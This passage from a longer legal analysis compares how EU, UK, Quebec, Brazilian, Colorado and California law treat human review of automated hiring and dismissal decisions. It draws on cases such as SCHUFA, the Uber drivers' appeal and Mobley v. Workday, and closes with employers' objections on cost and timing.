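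In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU held in December 2023 that a credit agency makes an automated decision by producing a score if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender chooses what to do with the result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan. Without this rule, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the lender would not know how the score was produced and the agency, which would know, would not count as having decided anything.

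The judgment was about credit, but its reasoning could extend to hiring. An employer that interviews only the applicants a vendor's tool marks "recommend" draws strongly on that mark, even if a recruiter sends the rejections. It is less clear who would owe the applicant a review. SCHUFA scored people on its own account, but many HR vendors process data on an employer's behalf, which usually leaves that duty with the employer.

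The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22 in February 2026. Employers may now leave most significant decisions to software, though stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. When they do, they must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention. A decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Under the ICO's draft guidance, ad hoc spot checks do not count as meaningful involvement.

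Quebec's law is unusually explicit about letting people explain themselves. Since September 2023, a business that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing has had to tell the person affected and, on request, give the reasons and main factors behind the decision. It must also let the person submit observations to an employee who is in a position to review the decision. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions, including those that define their professional profile, but since 2019 it has not required a human to carry out the review.

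All these rights apply only when software made the decision alone. An applicant may therefore have fewer rights if a recruiter opened their file for forty seconds than if nobody opened it, unless a court finds that forty seconds was not real involvement.

### Real and token involvement

Under the Working Party's guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's results without influencing them does not count as human involvement.

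On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown its staff's involvement in closing drivers' accounts to be much more than symbolic. Drivers from the UK and Portugal had sued after Uber closed their accounts over alleged fraud, which in effect dismissed them. Uber argued that software only flagged suspicious activity, that specialist staff then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before closing an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021. But Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers in person.

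The court reasonably expected Uber to prove what its reviewers did, since a driver cannot observe them. It also makes sense that the court considered the lack of a conversation with the driver, because a pattern of cancelled trips can look like fraud until the driver explains it. Requiring two employees to agree was not enough. The ruling does not bind courts in other countries, and it did not set a minimum review time or list of steps that would have been enough.

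California's privacy regulator has included a similar test in rules that employers must follow from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the rules apply when automated technology replaces human decision-making in employment. To stay outside the rules, an employer needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

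Where the rules apply, applicants and employees have rights to information about the system's logic, inputs and outputs, to opt out, and to appeal to a person, according to Lowenstein's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* (2025). An employer can generally refuse an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a reviewer who can overturn the decision and lets them send information for that reviewer to consider. The rules also cover only businesses that fall under California's consumer privacy act, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) says in *A view from DC* that this limit may leave many automated systems out of scope.

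### European duties that apply even when a person decides

The EU's AI Act classifies most HR tools as high-risk, including those that filter applications, evaluate candidates, monitor performance or inform decisions on promotion and dismissal. A tool does not fall outside this category just because a manager makes the final decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to build the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to inform workers and their representatives before using such a tool in the workplace.

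Neither article requires a person to review each decision or gives a rejected applicant the right to reply. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the tool's role in certain decisions that harm them, but giving an explanation does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision.

Employers were due to start complying on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the date for employment tools to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the new date. The duties will generally apply to tools put on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly.

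The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further but covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must employ enough overseers, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and may not punish them for doing so. A worker can also discuss the facts behind a decision with a designated contact person and request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks.

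Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Four days later, a courier's rights depended on whether her country had done so, because a directive does not normally bind private companies by itself.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado's SB 26-189 covers employees and applicants whenever a tool's output materially influences an employment decision. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the law has no exception for tools whose output a person reviews. The rules that Colorado's Department of Law adopted on 19 November 2026 go further and presume that a score or ranking influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding.

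In the recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, Staney (2026) quotes an example from the adopted text in which a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The state presumes that the scores mattered, but the manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. Relevant evidence includes an independent analysis of substantial other information, and enough time, authority and knowledge of the subject to carry it out. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

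The presumption settles only whether the law covers the decision. If it does, the employer must send a rejected applicant a notice within 30 days explaining the tool's role. She can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide to the extent commercially reasonable. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines this as review by someone who

- has the authority to approve, change or override the decision
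- has training for the task and considers the relevant primary evidence that is available
- does not default to the tool's output
- can find out what the output is for, what its main limitations are and which factors produced it.

The October draft of the rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) also required the reviewer to consider the person's individual circumstances and required the employer to protect the reviewer from steering and retaliation, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). Staney reports that the adopted text does not allow AI to assist in the review.

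Applicants can also correct inaccurate personal data, but the statute exempts opinions, predictions and scores. This right would not help candidate B, the payroll clerk who lost points after caring for a parent, because the two-year break in B's record is accurate. Only a review would give B a chance to explain it.

An earlier draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, dealt with economic circumstances more openly. In one of its examples, an employer infers an applicant's socioeconomic status from her work history and location, rejects her because of it, and must tell her so. Lawyers disagree about what the October revision requires. Mondaq reports that the revision dropped the separate duty to give the principal reasons, while National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come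 Into Focus* (2026) still lists the principal reasons, any inference used and any missing information as required disclosures.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged it in federal court. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The adopted rules become final 20 days after publication. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and employers have 60 days to correct a violation.

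Other states have adopted narrower or different measures. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists Connecticut and Illinois among the states with measures on automated employment decisions. Seyfarth describes the Illinois statute, which took effect in January 2026, as fundamentally a duty to disclose the use of AI.

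### Discipline and dismissal in California

California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. These provisions do not cover hiring.

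The reviewer may corroborate the decision with personnel files, work product, peer reviews or witness interviews. The Act also allows the reviewer to use the data that produced the output, which is a serious weakness. Suppose a faulty scanner missed a third of a dispatcher's loads and the software rated her as slow. A manager who checks the rating against the scanner's log will find that the two agree. The Act does not require the manager to ask the dispatcher, and it sets no standard for a reviewer's training, authority or time.

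The ban on using incomplete or misleading output is more promising, because a manager who knows the job could reject a rating that ignores hazardous loads as misleading, even if its arithmetic is right. The employee learns about the system's role only when the employer announces its decision. The notice must name someone she can contact, but it does not have to offer her an appeal. She can also request a description of her own data that the system used.

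Legislators weakened the bill before it became law. An analysis for the California Legislature describes an earlier version that required an independent investigation whenever an employer used an automated system's output to assist a decision. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed employees' rights to sue for damages and to receive a copy of their data from the previous 12 months. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the Act, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Once they show that an employer used an automated system for discipline, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

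### The vendor's liability

An applicant may have little idea whether an employer or its software rejected her. *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, tests whether she can sue the software vendor as well as the employer. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him based on his race, age and disability when he applied to companies that used them.

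In 2024 the court let him argue that Workday acted as those companies' agent, which would bring it under federal discrimination law. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* says the court found it plausible that the companies had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. How automated the tool was and how much authority it had over decisions were important to this conclusion.

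The court granted preliminary certification of a collective action in May 2025, and the plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint in March 2026 (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In mid-2026, Judge Rita Lin largely rejected Workday's latest attempt to have claims dismissed (Fellows 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). Lawyers at Duane Morris describe that ruling as mainly procedural. It dealt with the claims' connection to California and whether the new allegations went beyond the amendments the court had permitted.

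None of these rulings found that Workday had discriminated. Workday also argues that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a practice's unequal effects. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reports, while the California district court concluded the opposite in 2017.

Under the agency argument, a vendor's legal risk depends partly on how its customers use the tool. A customer has plausibly delegated the decision if the software rejects applicants and nobody reviews the rejections. If recruiters read the files and often disagree with the software, the vendor can argue that the recruiters made the decisions themselves. A vendor therefore has a reason to encourage real review, or at least to require it in its contracts.

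Colorado places a more specific duty on vendors. From January 2027, a developer must tell employers about a tool's known limitations and give them instructions for monitoring and human review, though it can withhold trade secrets. A recruiter who asks whether an interview tool works with foreign accents should then be told about any known limitations with them. Under the October draft rules, an employer also remained responsible if a staffing firm ran the tool and supplied the shortlist.

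### How the legal tests compare with effective review

| Law | What it does about deference | How the affected person can supply context |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Regulators and courts disregard token involvement | Expresses her point of view, if software decided |
| UK data protection law | Requires involvement to be "meaningful" | Makes representations, if software decided |
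| Quebec's privacy act | Nothing specific | Submits observations to someone who can review the decision |
| EU AI Act | Names automation bias and requires trained overseers | No right to reply under Articles 14 and 26 |
| Platform Work Directive | Gives overseers authority and protects them from punishment | Talks to a contact person and requests a review |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Forbids the reviewer to default to the output | Corrects data and requests a review |
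| California's privacy rules | Require analysis of the output and other information | Sends information with an appeal, where the employer offers one |
| California's SB 947 | Requires corroboration, possibly from the same data | No right to reply before the decision |

SB 947 comes closest to requiring only that a person be present. Colorado's definition is the most demanding. It covers two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out: the power to change the outcome, and enough knowledge of the case and the tool. But an employer cannot easily show that a reviewer did not default to the output, because a reviewer who agrees after careful thought leaves the same record as one who simply defers.

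Colorado's rules try to solve this with evidence about the review process, including the time available. That is better than asking for a signature, but the evidence can also include a decision that was inconsistent with the tool's output, so a manager might overrule a few recommendations just to have examples. The reviewer in the previous section would have 60 such examples, despite correcting only 3 errors.

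The AI Act aims to make reviewers aware of automation bias, which is desirable, but experiments on warnings give little reason to think that awareness alone makes them choose better. The Act's requirement that reviewers have authority and support is probably more useful, provided that employers interpret "support" to include time and access to the original recording. None of the laws in the table sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch or requires testing them on cases with known errors, so an employer could comply without knowing whether its reviewers notice mistakes.

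Legal definitions of a covered tool can also leave out AI that shapes a decision. Colorado excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. If an AI summary omits a candidate's best example, the hiring manager may reject her because of that omission, even without seeing a score. The law might not apply in that case.

The rights to reply are limited in a different way, because most of them start only after the decision and the person has to use them. Employers can do more than the law requires by asking for context before anyone decides, which would also lead to fewer formal reviews.

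### Employers' objections on cost and delay

Employers worry most about the number of reviews. Ogletree, an employment law firm, asks whether a company that rejects hundreds or thousands of applicants in Colorado could reasonably reconsider them all, and whether the answer would change if a CV-sorting tool had removed fifteen people. Fifteen reviews at 20 minutes each would take five hours. Colorado requires a review only when an applicant requests one, so the work for larger numbers depends on how many ask.

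The statute's "commercially reasonable" limit gives employers some protection from large numbers of requests. The October draft listed factors to consider, including the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the employer's capacity and the marginal cost of a review. An employer that refuses must support its decision with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). This prevents blanket refusals, but a small firm may spend more on justifying a refusal than on reading the file. Applicants cannot know in advance whether an employer will find their review worth its cost.

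Review can also come too late to be useful. Colorado gives employers 30 days after a rejection to send the notice and 45 days after a request to complete the review. An applicant who asks for a review on the day her notice arrives could wait until 75 days after the rejection, when someone else may already have the job. Holding every vacancy open that long would be expensive. Employers can avoid most of the problem by sending notices immediately and finishing reviews before they make an offer, but even a week's delay is difficult for a firm that needs to fill a job within days.

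Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several provisions went beyond the statute or were unworkable in practice. The state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. It had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this does not bind future enforcement.

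The complaint about timing is fair, because Colorado adopted its rules only six weeks before the Act takes effect, and an employer cannot design a review process, train staff and renegotiate vendor contracts that quickly. But the statute's definition of human review has been public since May, so employers could have started training reviewers before the rules were adopted. Any delay would also leave applicants without a review in the meantime. The argument about volume does not apply equally to every decision. A firm that dismisses 20 people a year could spend three hours on each case and use only 60 hours a year.

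The Chamber asked for the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules are published, or for a grace period. Failing that, it wanted the state to phase them in, starting with those that have the greatest impact, such as meaningful human review.
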